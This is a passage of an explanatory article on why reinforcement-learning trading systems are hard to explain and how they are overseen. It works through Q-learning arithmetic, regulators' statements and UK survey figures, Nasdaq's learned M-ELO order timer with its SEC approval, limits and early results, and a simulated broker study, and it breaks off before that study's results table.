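# Why reinforcement-learning systems in finance are hard to explain, and how they can be overseen

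## What a learning trading system does and what explaining it would mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting the system to score higher. In finance, researchers and a few firms have used it to decide when to trade, what prices to offer and how to split a large order into pieces. A programmer specifies what the system observes, what it may do and how its results are scored, but doesn't write the decision rule. The rule is a set of numbers produced by training over many trials.

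The people responsible for a learning trading system can read every number in it and record every calculation it performs, and still be unable to say briefly and accurately why it sold at 10:31 rather than 10:32, or what it would do on a day unlike any in its training. How serious this is depends on what explaining means, and working that out requires some detail about markets and how the system learns.

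### Order books, execution and market making

Most stock exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of the outstanding offers to buy and sell a security at stated prices. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is 100.00 and the lowest offer to sell is 100.02. Traders call the gap between them the spread. They call the smallest amount the price can move, here 0.01, a tick. A seller can accept 100.00 immediately, or add an offer to the book at 100.02 and wait. The seller who waits may get the higher price, but the market may fall first and the shares may end up selling at 99.97.

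The choice is harder for large orders. A pension fund that tried to sell 500,000 shares at once would exhaust the buyers at 100.00, then those at 99.99, and so on down the book, while other traders noticed and lowered their own offers. Funds therefore use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into smaller ones and decides when and how to trade them. Selling fast pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the remaining shares exposed to price changes in the meantime. Older execution algorithms follow a fixed formula, such as selling in proportion to the usual trading volume at each time of day. A learned one can respond to the state of the book in ways that nobody specified.

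A market maker has a related problem. It continuously offers to buy and sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. If it buys at 100.00 and sells at 100.02, it earns two ticks a share. But if only sellers turn up, it accumulates shares while the price may be falling, and some of those sellers may be better informed than it is. It has to decide how far apart to set its prices and when to shift both to reduce its holdings. For both market makers and execution algorithms, how good an action is depends heavily on what happens afterwards, and RL is a method for this kind of problem.

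### Learning from reward

In RL, the agent is the system that observes and acts. It observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. For an agent that sells shares, the state might contain the quantity left to sell, the time remaining, and the prices and quantities in the order book. The action might be to sell some shares now or to wait, and the reward might be the negative of each sale's cost in ticks. The agent's policy is the learned rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state.

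A policy that took account only of the next reward would go wrong immediately. Waiting costs nothing this second, so the agent would always wait, until the deadline forced it to sell everything at any price. Many RL methods avoid this by estimating a Q-value: the total future reward from taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards. If the policy is always to take the action with the highest Q-value, then correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

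Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen next. The equation defines each Q-value in terms of later ones, so the value of a sale at 10:31 depends on the values of possible sales at 10:32, which in turn depend on the values at 10:33.

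An agent in a real market does not have the probabilities needed to calculate this average, so it starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them. After each step, it adds the reward it has just received to its current estimate for the next state, then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards that total. Other RL methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, though they usually also use an estimate of future reward during training.

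### One decision worked through

Take an agent with a single block of shares to sell. Selling now costs 2 ticks. If the agent waits, the cost will be 1 tick with probability 0.6 and 2.5 ticks with probability 0.4. With no discounting (γ = 1), the two Q-values are:

Q(sell) = −2

Q(wait) = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−2.5) = −1.6

Since −1.6 is higher than −2, the agent waits.

Waiting has the higher expected value whenever the chance of the good outcome exceeds one third. At a chance of 0.4, waiting would be worth −1.9, and the agent would still wait even though the price was more likely to get worse. The explanation that it waited because the price would probably improve therefore fits this example but is not the general rule. The reason for the action is an estimate over possible futures, most of which never happen. The outcome neither confirms nor refutes that reason. With the original numbers,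 waiting costs more than selling would have in four cases out of ten, but the decision is still right by the agent's own measure.

The arithmetic above starts from known probabilities, but a typical Q-learning agent stores or calculates only the result, −1.6, without the 0.6 and 0.4 behind it. A bet with a 90% chance of losing 1 tick and a 10% chance of losing 7 also loses 1.6 on average. A risk manager would regard that as a very different bet, but the agent's output would be identical.

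### Four questions that "explain it" can mean

When a client, an auditor or a supervisor asks for an explanation of a trade, they may be asking any of the following:

1. What did the system compute?
2. Why did it choose this action?
3. What would it do in another situation?
4. Why did training produce this policy and not a different one?

Logging and replay show what the system computed. The firm stores the state as the agent received it, the version of the learned numbers then in use, any random draw that entered the choice, and the order that went out. Anyone who runs the same calculation again should get the same result. This is possible in principle but takes care in practice, because two processors can round the same sum differently and the exchange's published record of the book may not match what reached the agent at that instant. Replay recovers the decision pathway, the chain from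 inputs through the model's calculations to an action and from one action to the next. In the example, it would return only −2, −1.6 and the decision to wait.

Explaining why the agent chose to wait means saying what about the state made waiting worth −1.6, which is already much harder. Several techniques offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Some give each input a share of the credit for the output, and others train a simpler model to imitate the complex one. These techniques can show which inputs change the value, but they don't recover the possible futures behind it, because the agent has already averaged those into a single number.

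It is hard to establish how the agent would behave in other situations because, although a tester can feed it any state and see what it does, there are too many states to test. An order book with ten price levels on each side, and only ten possible quantities at each level, has 10²⁰ configurations, and a tester who checked a million of them every second would need about three million years. Testers therefore check a sample, but a sample supports conclusions about untested states only if the policy behaves similarly in similar states, and training a neural network does not guarantee this. The states that most worry a supervisor, such as a crash or an exchange outage, are also those the agent met rarely or never in training. A gap like this between training conditions and conditions of use is called distribution shift. A live agent's own orders also change the book it observes next, so testing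 isolated states can miss behaviour that only emerges over a sequence of them.

The policy that training produces depends partly on luck. Suppose the estimate for waiting is −1.6, and each new experience moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest result. One bad outcome takes it to −1.69. Six in a row take it to about −2.02, which is below the value of selling, and from then on the agent sells. The chance of six bad outcomes in a row is only 0.4%, but a training run passes through so many states that some will have had such a streak. Once the agent stops waiting, it also stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. Builders reduce this problem, but don't eliminate it, by making the agent occasionally try actions that look worse. Two runs of the same code with different random seeds (the numbers that start off the computer's random draws) can therefore end with opposite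 policies in the same state. If the agent is a neural network, a correction in one state also shifts the estimates in others, because all its Q-values depend on the same learned numbers.

### Two senses of complexity

People often say these systems are hard to explain because they are too complex. "Complex" can refer to two properties, and a policy can have one without the other.

One difficulty is the size of the learned parts and the way they interact. Even a small neural network, with 784 inputs, two layers of 32 units and ten outputs, contains more than 26,000 weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A patient reader could work through a plain sum of 26,000 terms one at a time, but in a network the effect of one weight depends on many others. For example, a large quantity on offer might raise the Q-value of waiting when the spread is wide and lower it when the spread is narrow,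 with the switch between the two depending on the time left. The count can also overstate how complex a network is. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks for image recognition, describes a training method that yields equally good networks with a fraction of the weights, and cites a study in which researchers could guess as many as 95% of a model's weights from the remaining 5%.

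The other property is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour, called Kolmogorov complexity or algorithmic complexity. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones is long, but a one-line program can print it. If a rule such as "wait unless the spread is one tick or there is less than a minute left" reproduced everything an agent did, that rule would be an excellent explanation, however large the agent's network.

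Such rules do exist for some learned tasks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives the example of MinAtar, a set of simplified video games in which a few instructions (track the ball, move under it) are enough to play well. The preprint argues that most tasks people train networks for have no such program, and it describes a test on one of them. The experimenters asked Astra, OpenAI's language model, to write out the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, in one reply and without access to the images. A network of that design reaches 96.7% accuracy after ordinary training, and a crude method that compares each image with the average image of each digit reaches 82.0%. Astra's networks did far better than chance but worse than the crude method, and they recognised 9s only 17–23% of the time.

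This is suggestive evidence at best. One model's failure in a single reply does not show that no short program exists, and computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary behaviour. People have to find out case by case whether a given trading policy is more like the ball game or more like the digits.

The idea of a shortest program also has a catch, because a fairly short program for any learned policy may already be available, namely the training code together with the data and the random seed. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They argued that, for now, people understand such networks best through how they develop and learn,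 although compact descriptions of the trained networks may come one day. However, the dataset is not compact at all, as the review of image-recognition networks notes.

An RL agent that trains in a simulator generates its own data by acting, so if the simulator is short, a few hundred lines of code and a seed may be enough to regenerate every weight. An agent that trains on years of market records still needs those records. Reading the code would not tell someone whether the agent waits or sells in a particular state. They would have to run the program, which would give them the same unreadable weights as before. The training recipe is more useful for explaining why training produced this policy, since an investigator can change the reward or the seed, train again and compare the results.

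### The claim that even the creators cannot explain

The claim that nobody can explain these models has a source in banking supervision. In a speech titled *What Are We Learning about Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services?*, Brainard (2018), then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said it was possible that "no one, including the algorithm's creators, can easily explain why" a model had produced its results.

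Her claim was more cautious than the version usually repeated. She said that an easy explanation might not be possible, depending on the algorithms used. She was discussing machine learning in banks generally, with examples including credit scoring, fraud detection and chatbots. She mentioned trading only briefly and did not discuss RL. Part of the opacity she had in mind came from vendors keeping the workings of the models they sell to banks secret, rather than from the mathematics. She did not conclude that banks should avoid such models. She thought that how far a firm could rely on an approach it did not fully understand would depend on the use and the risks, and she considered consumer lending, where US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, an especially acute case.

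Six years later, Jonathan Hall described something closer to learned trading. Hall was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the stability of the financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) asked whether firms' use of AI models could endanger that stability. According to Reuters (2024), he thought it viable for investment firms to develop "deep trading agents", which would operate semi-autonomously and which human traders would only partly understand, because the strategies could change as they ran. He did not report that firms had built such agents, and neither speech supplies evidence about any particular system.

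### How far finance uses AI, and how well firms understand it

The most detailed public figures come from surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of the 118 responding firms were using AI. Among firms that used it or planned to within three years, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they had, and 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of models from outside suppliers. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explainability method, most often one that ranks inputs by how much they contribute to a model's predictions.

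The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, but warns that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024. Most of the detailed findings rest on 105 fuller responses. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems. These percentages are not comparable with the 46% and 34% reported in 2024, so they cannot show whether understanding has improved.

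Firms report all of this about themselves, and "understanding" could refer to any of the four questions above. An engineer who built a network knows its design and training code well, and could honestly report deep technical understanding without being able to predict what the network would do in a market crash.

The surveys are also a poor guide to RL. In the 2024 edition, the Bank broke down AI uses by type of model. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, came first at 32%, and the Bank's account of the other types does not mention RL. This doesn't show that firms weren't using it, because RL is a way of training, and an RL agent built on a neural network could be counted under "neural networks" or "proprietary models". The 2026 survey covered "AI agents", which 80% of the fuller respondents had deployed, but the industry uses that term for any software that carries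 out tasks with some independence, however it was trained. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin notes that fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact decisions such as executing trades, even including planned deployments. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, likewise reported that autonomous trading and execution remained a limited use.

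Very few uses of RL in live trading have been publicly confirmed. Nasdaq has described one, Dynamic M-ELO, an order type with a learned timer, and the Royal Bank of Canada has described another, Aiden, which it uses to execute clients' orders. The true number is probably higher, since a firm that profits from a learned policy has good reason not to advertise it, but outsiders can't tell how much higher. Much of the public evidence about how RL agents trade comes from simulations.

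## Nasdaq's learned order timer

Nasdaq's US stock exchange began using Dynamic M-ELO in 2024. Its agent sets how many milliseconds a certain type of order must wait before it can trade, but doesn't buy or sell anything itself. A US exchange has to file changes to its rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, so Nasdaq had to describe the agent in public, answer objections and commit to limits. A firm trading with its own money would not have had to do this.

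Two documents in the file contain most of the detail. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) contains the proposal, the objections and the SEC's reasons for approving the proposal that September. The Nasdaq white paper *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes* (Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent was built and tested.

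### Why an order would wait

A Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, is a hidden order to trade at the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer across US exchanges. If the bid is 100.00 and the offer is 100.02, the buyer and seller trade at 100.01, which is 0.01 better for each than accepting the other side's displayed price. The risk for each is adverse selection, which means trading with someone better informed. A fast trader who detects that the price is about to drop can sell at 100.01 to a pension fund that could have bought at 99.98 a moment later.

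M-ELO protects its users by making every order wait through a holding period before it can trade. M-ELOs trade only with other M-ELOs, so both sides have waited, though a variant can also trade with ordinary midpoint orders that have waited equally long. A trader whose advantage lasts a few milliseconds has little reason to use such an order. But waiting has a drawback for everyone else too, because a matching order may disappear in the meantime.

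Nasdaq set the holding period at 500 milliseconds in 2018 and cut it to 10 in 2020. It had calculated from past trades that the cut would change the average price movement after a trade by only 0.10 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%). Customers then reported that even 10 milliseconds was sometimes longer than they needed. Nasdaq concluded that a shorter holding period would be safe only while prices were stable, so it asked its AI group for a timer that could adjust accordingly.

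### What the agent observes and does

Each stock's timer starts the trading day at a holding period of 1.25 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds, the agent either leaves that timer alone or moves it up or down by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. The timer must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, which leaves ten possible settings. A trading day has 780 of these 30-second periods, and in Nasdaq's simulations the timer changed in about 140 of them. A change also applies to orders already waiting, so no order becomes eligible later than one that arrived after it.

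The state is a set of 142 numbers. Some describe the last 30 seconds, and others cover periods of up to five trading days. They include the spread, the variability of the midpoint, the sizes of recent trades, the number of firms placing M-ELO buy and sell orders, the quantity of unmatched bids and the current timer. Several come from simulated trades, so an outsider could not reconstruct the whole state from public prices.

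A neural network with more than 35,000 parameters turns these numbers into five Q-values, one for each action, and the system takes the action with the highest Q-value. The network isn't much larger than the digit-recognising one in the previous section. According to Nasdaq, the same inputs for the same stock should produce the same decision on different days, as long as the network hasn't been retrained in between.

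### How a Double Deep Q-Network learns

An agent with 142 inputs has too many possible states to keep its Q-values in a table, so a deep Q-network estimates them with a neural network. During training, the agent stores each experience as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It then draws batches of these experiences and adjusts the network's weights to bring each estimate closer to a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is the quantity inside the average in the Bellman equation.

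Taking the maximum tends to select an estimate that is too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The larger estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5. The agent then carries that overestimate back into the values of earlier states.

A Double Deep Q-Network uses two copies of the network, a main one and a target one, and splits the work between them:

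target = r + γ · Q_target(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_main(s′, a′)

The main network picks the next action and the target network scores it. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the target network is a slower-changing version of the main one and shares some of its errors. If their errors were independent, the average in the example would be 0, the correct value. Kafkes and colleagues stress a different benefit, that a slowly changing target makes training more stable. Their text and pseudocode differ on which of the two networks receives a weighted average of both sets of weights.

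They also changed the agent's memory to store only experiences with a non-zero reward, sorted by the part of the reward they affected so that both parts get enough attention. The agent therefore doesn't store 30-second periods in which nothing happens, which could make up most of the day for a rarely traded stock.

### The reward and its odd sign

The reward combines two measures. The fill rate is the number of shares traded divided by the total number of shares in incoming orders. Markout measures how far the midpoint M moves after a trade, here over one second:

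markout = 10,000 × |M(t) − M(t + 1s)| / M(t + 1s)

If the midpoint is 100.01 at the time of the trade and 100.02 a second later, the markout is about 1 basis point. The formula treats a move in either direction as bad, since one of the two parties would have done better to wait. A high fill rate and a low markout are therefore the goals. Kafkes and colleagues print the reward as follows, with the comparison in each bracket being a simulated 10-millisecond timer:

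reward = λ × average(markout with agent − markout at 10 ms) + (1 − λ) × (fill rate with agent − fill rate at 10 ms)

The average weights each trade by its number of shares. The factor λ sets the balance between the two goals, and the white paper doesn't give λ's value.

The first term has the wrong sign as printed. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the agent lowers the markout from 1.0 to 0.9 and raises the fill rate from 0.30 to 0.36. The reward is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.06 = −0.02, which is negative even though the agent improved on both measures. With the subtraction reversed, the reward would be +0.08. The formula the team used to report its results has the same problem. The fall in markout would be reported as −10%, though the team explains that positive numbers are improvements.

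This is probably an error in the notation, not the training. According to the paper, its reporting formula suits quantities that can be positive or negative, but markout as the paper defines it can take only one sign. Nasdaq's list of inputs also contains several "signed" markouts. The code may have used a signed measure for which higher is better, while the paper printed the definition of a different one. If so, the code would have to take one side's view, because a buyer's gain from a price move is the seller's loss and a signed average over both sides of every trade is always zero. The choice of side would then matter.

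The appendix doesn't settle the point, because its pseudocode refers to a "reward" without defining it. An agent trained on the printed formula would favour trades followed by large price movements. A reviewer would therefore need the code to confirm what the live agent had learned to maximise.

### Training in a simulated market

The training data came from the first quarter of 2022 and covered 380 of the 6,257 symbols (stocks and funds) that traded with M-ELOs, leaving out about 94% of them. The 380 accounted for about 67% of M-ELO volume, and Nasdaq said they included both heavily and thinly traded securities.

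An untrained agent has to try things at random, and Nasdaq could not let it do that with customers' orders, so the team built a simulator. It fed historical orders through a matching engine while the agent controlled the timer. But the historical data showed only what customers did when the wait was 10 milliseconds. To estimate which orders customers would have cancelled under other timers, the simulator randomly drew whether each order would be cancelled and when. It based the odds on how often that customer had cancelled orders in that stock at that time of day. The paper describes no adjustment for customers who would have sent different orders under another timer, or for faster traders whom a shorter wait might attract.

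To validate the simulator, the team ran it at 10 milliseconds and compared the resulting trades with the real ones. The paper reports "high RMSE values", averaging above 0.95 and all greater than 0.88, as evidence of a good match. But RMSE normally stands for root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between simulated and real values, so a perfect match scores zero and higher values are worse. Numbers just below 1 look more like a correlation coefficient or the related R², for which 1 is the best score. The authors probably used the wrong name, but their appendix doesn't define the measure.

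If it was a correlation, it would be a weaker test than it sounds, because a simulator that produced exactly 80% of the real trades in every period would correlate perfectly with history. The paper reports that the simulator produced slightly too few trades. A test at 10 milliseconds also can't show that the simulator was right about waits of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds, for which there was no historical data to compare.

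In this simulator, the agent raised the fill rate by 20.3% and lowered the markout by 11.4% relative to the fixed timer. Each test day used a model trained only on earlier days. In a press release, Nasdaq (2023) advertised a combined improvement of over 30% in testing, which is the sum of the two percentages. The typical symbol gained less, with median improvements of 11.8% in fill rate and 3.8% in markout, and the markout got worse for at least a quarter of symbols.

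The team also compared the agent with simpler timers. A fixed wait of 0.25 milliseconds had a higher fill rate than the agent, which is unsurprising, since the shortest wait gives orders the least time to disappear. One critic reads the paper's chart as showing that a timer that switched at random between the permitted settings also had a higher fill rate than the agent, with a gain of roughly 22%. Almost any shorter wait would thus have produced most of the improvement in fill rate. The case for a learned timer depends on markout, and the paper's formulas for markout are its least clear.

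### Why one decision is hard to explain

Suppose a customer asks why the timer for a stock went down by 0.25 milliseconds at 10:31. Over the next ten minutes the agent makes 20 decisions with five options each, which allows up to 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, sequences of actions. (The true number is lower, because some steps have no effect at the ends of the range.)

A log would show the one sequence of timers the agent followed, but there are too many possible sequences to justify the first step by checking every alternative. Each timer changes which orders trade, and those trades enter later states, so an investigator can't evaluate the 20 decisions separately. Kafkes and colleagues used RL because, they said, other machine-learning methods would have required them to simulate a large and possibly unmanageable number of timer paths. The agent uses a Q-value instead of comparing all those paths.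 Like the −1.6 for waiting in the previous section, that value doesn't show what went into it.

Nasdaq tried to show what drives the timer's decisions. It varied one input at a time, held the others constant and recorded the effect on the timer. Increases in 27 inputs tended to lengthen the wait, and increases in 25 tended to shorten it. Nasdaq's SEC filing lists the other 90 as context-dependent or as having no definitive correlation.

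Some of the tendencies make sense. The wait got longer when the midpoint had been more variable or the spread wider, and shorter when typical trades were larger. Others are puzzling. More unmatched bids shortened the wait, but more unmatched offers lengthened it. The paper explains the effect of unmatched bids by associating them with calm periods and high fill rates. The wait also got longer when more firms had placed M-ELO buy orders over the past day, but shorter when more had done so over the past five days. These patterns may have a market reason, or they may be quirks of one quarter's data.

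An input's average effect does not explain a particular decision, even when that effect makes sense. An agent might lengthen the wait when the spread and the trade size are both high or both low, and shorten it when one is high and the other is low. If the four combinations are equally common, a wide spread goes with a longer wait half the time, and the correlation between spread and wait is zero. Yet in every decision, switching the spread alone between high and low would have reversed the result. Some of Nasdaq's 90 context-dependent inputs could work like this. Conversely, an input with a strong average effect may have made no difference at 10:31, because the other inputs were enough to determine the result.

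The team also calculated Shapley values, a post-hoc form of feature attribution that divides credit for a model's output among its inputs. The team notes that these values add up to the highest Q-value, so they divide credit for that Q-value and not for the choice of action. Suppose shortening the wait has a Q-value of 5.0 and leaving it alone has 4.9, and large recent trades have added 3 to both. Trade size gets most of the credit for the 5.0, but without it the values would be 2.0 and 1.9 and the agent would make the same choice. Dividing credit for the 5.0 therefore doesn't explain the difference of 0.1, which is what the customer is asking about.

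When Nasdaq replaces the network with a retrained version, an accurate explanation of the old one no longer describes the system in use. Because markets change, Nasdaq planned to retrain the network every week outside trading hours. The white paper describes freezing the first few layers and letting the rest adjust to recent data. Nasdaq uses the new version only if it does better on fill rate and markout than the current one. After a replacement, a state that led to a shorter wait on Friday may lead to a longer one on Monday.

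Nasdaq promised to warn traders before introducing a version that it expected to change fill rates or markouts by 10% or more. But a new version that lengthened the wait in half the stocks and shortened it in the other half might leave the average fill rate and markout unchanged. Nasdaq also promised to keep every version and show it to the SEC on request, which is more useful to an investigator. Someone with two consecutive versions could run both on the same recorded states and count how often their decisions differed, even without being able to explain either version.

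### What critics told the SEC

Joseph Saluzzi, a partner at the brokerage Themis, questioned whether the order type needed to be so complex and complained that Nasdaq had disclosed only some of the 142 inputs. Nasdaq then published the full list. Another commenter called the list "vague, confusing, and perfunctory", with unexplained terms such as "synthetic mark-out", and said the white paper was no substitute for a plain-English description. Nasdaq rewrote the explanations and amended its rule to define how the system assesses the market.

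The deeper dispute was about discretion. SEC rules require an exchange to match orders by "established, non-discretionary methods", whereas a broker may use judgement. The second commenter argued that Dynamic M-ELO did not meet this requirement, because the same order in the same market conditions could have different waits in May and August just because the model had been retrained. The commenter contrasted this with IEX, a rival exchange whose rulebook details how a comparable order type works.

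Nasdaq replied that a change of weights is not an exercise of human judgement, and that the system cannot deviate from its algorithm between retrainings. It added that exchanges already use random timers to settle some races between orders. The SEC accepted the argument. Nasdaq fixes the weights before the trading day begins and does not change them until the next retraining, so the SEC considered the method to be established in advance. The SEC also declined to hold Nasdaq to the level of detail in IEX's rulebook.

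The commenter and the SEC applied different tests. The commenter wanted traders to be able to reproduce a decision from the published rules, which they can't do when the decision comes from a learned policy with unpublished weights. The SEC asked whether Nasdaq could intervene in an individual order, and any program that runs as written passes that test, however opaque it is.

On fairness, Nasdaq reported that fill rate and markout both improved at least somewhat for every firm it tested. The tests covered the firms responsible for more than 95% of M-ELO activity, and the commenter objected that the remaining firms might include the unusual cases. Nasdaq then analysed those firms and found that their results varied more, but that each firm's simulated fill rate was the same or better. The SEC does not mention these firms' markouts in its account of the reply.

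Nasdaq also argued that manipulation would be difficult, partly because the timer depends on many inputs whose weights can change. The SEC agreed, so the complexity that makes the agent hard to explain counted in its favour. Nasdaq's other argument was that the timer responds to conditions across the market, not to participants' M-ELO activity in a given stock. That is hard to reconcile with its own list of inputs, which includes unmatched M-ELO bids and the number of firms placing M-ELO orders. In a thinly traded stock, one firm could account for most of those numbers.

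The SEC called the model's complete details "not readily intelligible" for most purposes, and thought even Nasdaq would find it immensely difficult to predict precisely which wait the model would choose. The SEC approved the proposal because it understood the kind of decision the agent makes, the two goals, the inputs, the conditions for retraining and the limits. It relied largely on Nasdaq's tests and commitments, and its order describes no test of the model by SEC staff.

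### How the limits work

The agent can only move a timer among ten settings. It can't alter an order's price, size or direction, or make it trade beyond the customer's price limit. If a market crash produces a state unlike anything in training, the worst the agent can do is choose 0.25 milliseconds where 2.5 would have been better, or the reverse. Nasdaq needs the SEC's approval to change the range, the size of the steps, the 30-second interval or the inputs, but not to change the model's weights.

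A second control overrides the agent when prices become unstable. Each time the best bid or offer changes, the system measures the range between the highest and lowest midpoints of the last three seconds. If the range exceeds a threshold, the holding period immediately rises to 12 milliseconds and stays there for 750 milliseconds. That 750-millisecond period restarts if the range still exceeds the threshold at a later price change. In Nasdaq's example, a range of 5 cents exceeds a threshold of 3 cents and triggers the rule. The system sets the threshold for each stock so that the rule would have classed about 1% of the previous trading day, or just under four minutes, as unstable. The 12-millisecond holding period also applies when trading resumes after a halt and when the agent's signal fails to arrive.

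This override is a written rule with one measurement and one threshold, so its effects can be fully explained. If someone asks why the wait was 12 milliseconds, the full answer is that the midpoint moved 5 cents in three seconds and the limit was 3. The team added the rule because some sharp price moves were over before the agent's next decision was due. The rule takes over in the conditions where a mistake would do the most harm, but it doesn't make the agent any easier to understand.

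The limits on the timer don't cap the money lost. In July 2023, M-ELO trades averaged about $625 million a day, or 0.12% of the US market in listed shares. If a poor policy cost one side of those trades an extra tenth of a basis point, the loss would come to about $6,200 a day. That is small for a market of this size, but it could go unnoticed for a long time because every wait would be within the permitted range, so Nasdaq still has to monitor results. The narrow range also limits what the agent can gain. An execution algorithm that could adjust its selling only this slightly would hardly be worth building.

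### The first months of live use

Nasdaq began moving stocks to the new timer in April 2024 and finished in mid-May. Markets Media reported that on a results call that July, Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, described the timer as a premium-priced product that gave clients a higher fill rate for large orders at the midpoint.

Nasdaq's monthly statistics looked less favourable. The commenter who had written the four letters compared March 2024, the last full month of the fixed timer, with May. Fill rates were lower in all seven size categories, falling from 86.0% to 80.0% for orders of up to 100 shares and from 10.9% to 10.3% for those above 5,000. Markouts were worse in six of eight categories by 0.1 or 0.2 basis points, though the figures were given only to the nearest tenth. Friedman may have been comparing Dynamic M-ELO with other midpoint orders rather than with the fixed-timer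 version, but the simulations had predicted an improvement over that version.

Two months of averages can't show the cause. Market volatility was similar in March and May, so it probably isn't the cause. The agent may have done badly on the thousands of symbols outside its training set, or the simulator's predictions of when customers would cancel may have been wrong. The shorter wait may also have attracted customers who cancel quickly if they don't trade, which would lower the fill rate without making anyone else worse off. Nasdaq could separate these possibilities by running the fixed and learned timers on randomly chosen stocks in the same weeks, and it wouldn't have to explain any single decision to do so.

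Nasdaq had promised to publish how often the timer changed, but the commenter could not find those figures in the May report. Nasdaq also told traders that some stocks with a new listing or a corporate action, such as a merger or a split, might return to the old 10-millisecond timer during the second half of May. The people running the agent could choose that setting, although the agent itself could not. The approved rule allowed waits of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds, or of 12 milliseconds, and the commenter could find no provision for 10.

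## Simulated brokers and market makers whose training can be checked

Researchers write the rules of a simulated market themselves, so for some simple markets they can calculate the right action in every state. In any simulator, they can also choose which conditions an agent trains on and which to hold back for testing. They can then measure how far a learned policy is from a good one and, with more work, explain why. Nobody can compare Nasdaq's timer with the best possible timer, because nobody knows what the best one would do.

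### A broker game with a known solution

Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained an agent to play the broker in a game that mathematicians had already solved. The broker serves an informed trader, who has a signal about where the price is heading, and uninformed clients, who buy and sell at a randomly varying rate. When clients buy, the broker sells to them and goes short, meaning that it owes shares it must buy back, so it trades in the open market to offset the position. Like an execution algorithm, it must balance speed against risk. Trading costs grow with the square of the trading rate, but a slow broker can be hurt by price moves that the informed trader may have foreseen. At the end of the session, the broker's payoff is its cash plus the value of its remaining shares, minus the square of the number of shares left.

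The best trading rate turns out to be a weighted sum of five numbers:

rate = w₁ × broker's inventory + w₂ × informed trader's inventory + w₃ × price impact so far + w₄ × signal + w₅ × uninformed clients' trading rate

The weights depend only on the time left, and a standard set of equations gives their values. This makes the policy unusually easy to explain. A reader can work out how much each term contributed to a trade and, by putting in different numbers, what the broker would do in another state.

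Wong and Campajola derived the agent's reward from the payoff and checked numerically that the two agreed at every step. Their results therefore can't be due to an error like the wrong sign in Nasdaq's white paper.

### How PPO learns

They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. PPO uses two networks. The actor takes in the state and produces a probability distribution over actions, which in this game is an average trading rate and a spread around it. The critic estimates the total future reward from the state if the actor carries on as it is. Training repeats a cycle:

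1. The actor trades for a while, drawing each action at random from its distribution.
2. For each action, the program calculates an advantage, which is how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated.
3. The program adjusts the actor to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. It moves the critic's estimates towards the rewards that followed, discards the batch and starts again.

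Suppose the critic's estimate for a state is 0.10, the actor happens to buy at a rate of 12, and the rest of the session brings in 0.16. The advantage is +0.06, so rates near 12 become more likely. (In practice, the calculation mixes the rewards received with the critic's estimates for later states.) But the good result may have been luck, so PPO limits how far one batch can move the actor. With the setting used here, it maximises the average of

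min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where A is the advantage, ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing until the next batch.

PPO gives an investigator less information than Q-learning does. Nasdaq's network produces a Q-value for each of its five options, so a log shows how close the second-best option was to the best. A PPO actor gives only the probability of each action. To find out why it made one trading rate more likely than another, an investigator has to estimate the value of each rate separately.

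### What the broker learned

Wong and Campajola began with an easier version of the game in which the uninformed clients don't trade. After four million practice decisions, a plain neural network came fairly close to the formula. Its trading rate was typically off by 5.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, which lowered its payoff by about 0.045.

Then they switched the uninformed clients on. They tested the plain network and a network with memory, first with all the information in the formula and then with the informed trader's signal and inventory hidden. For the second case, they gave the formula estimates of the hidden numbers, worked out from past orders. The average payoffs were:

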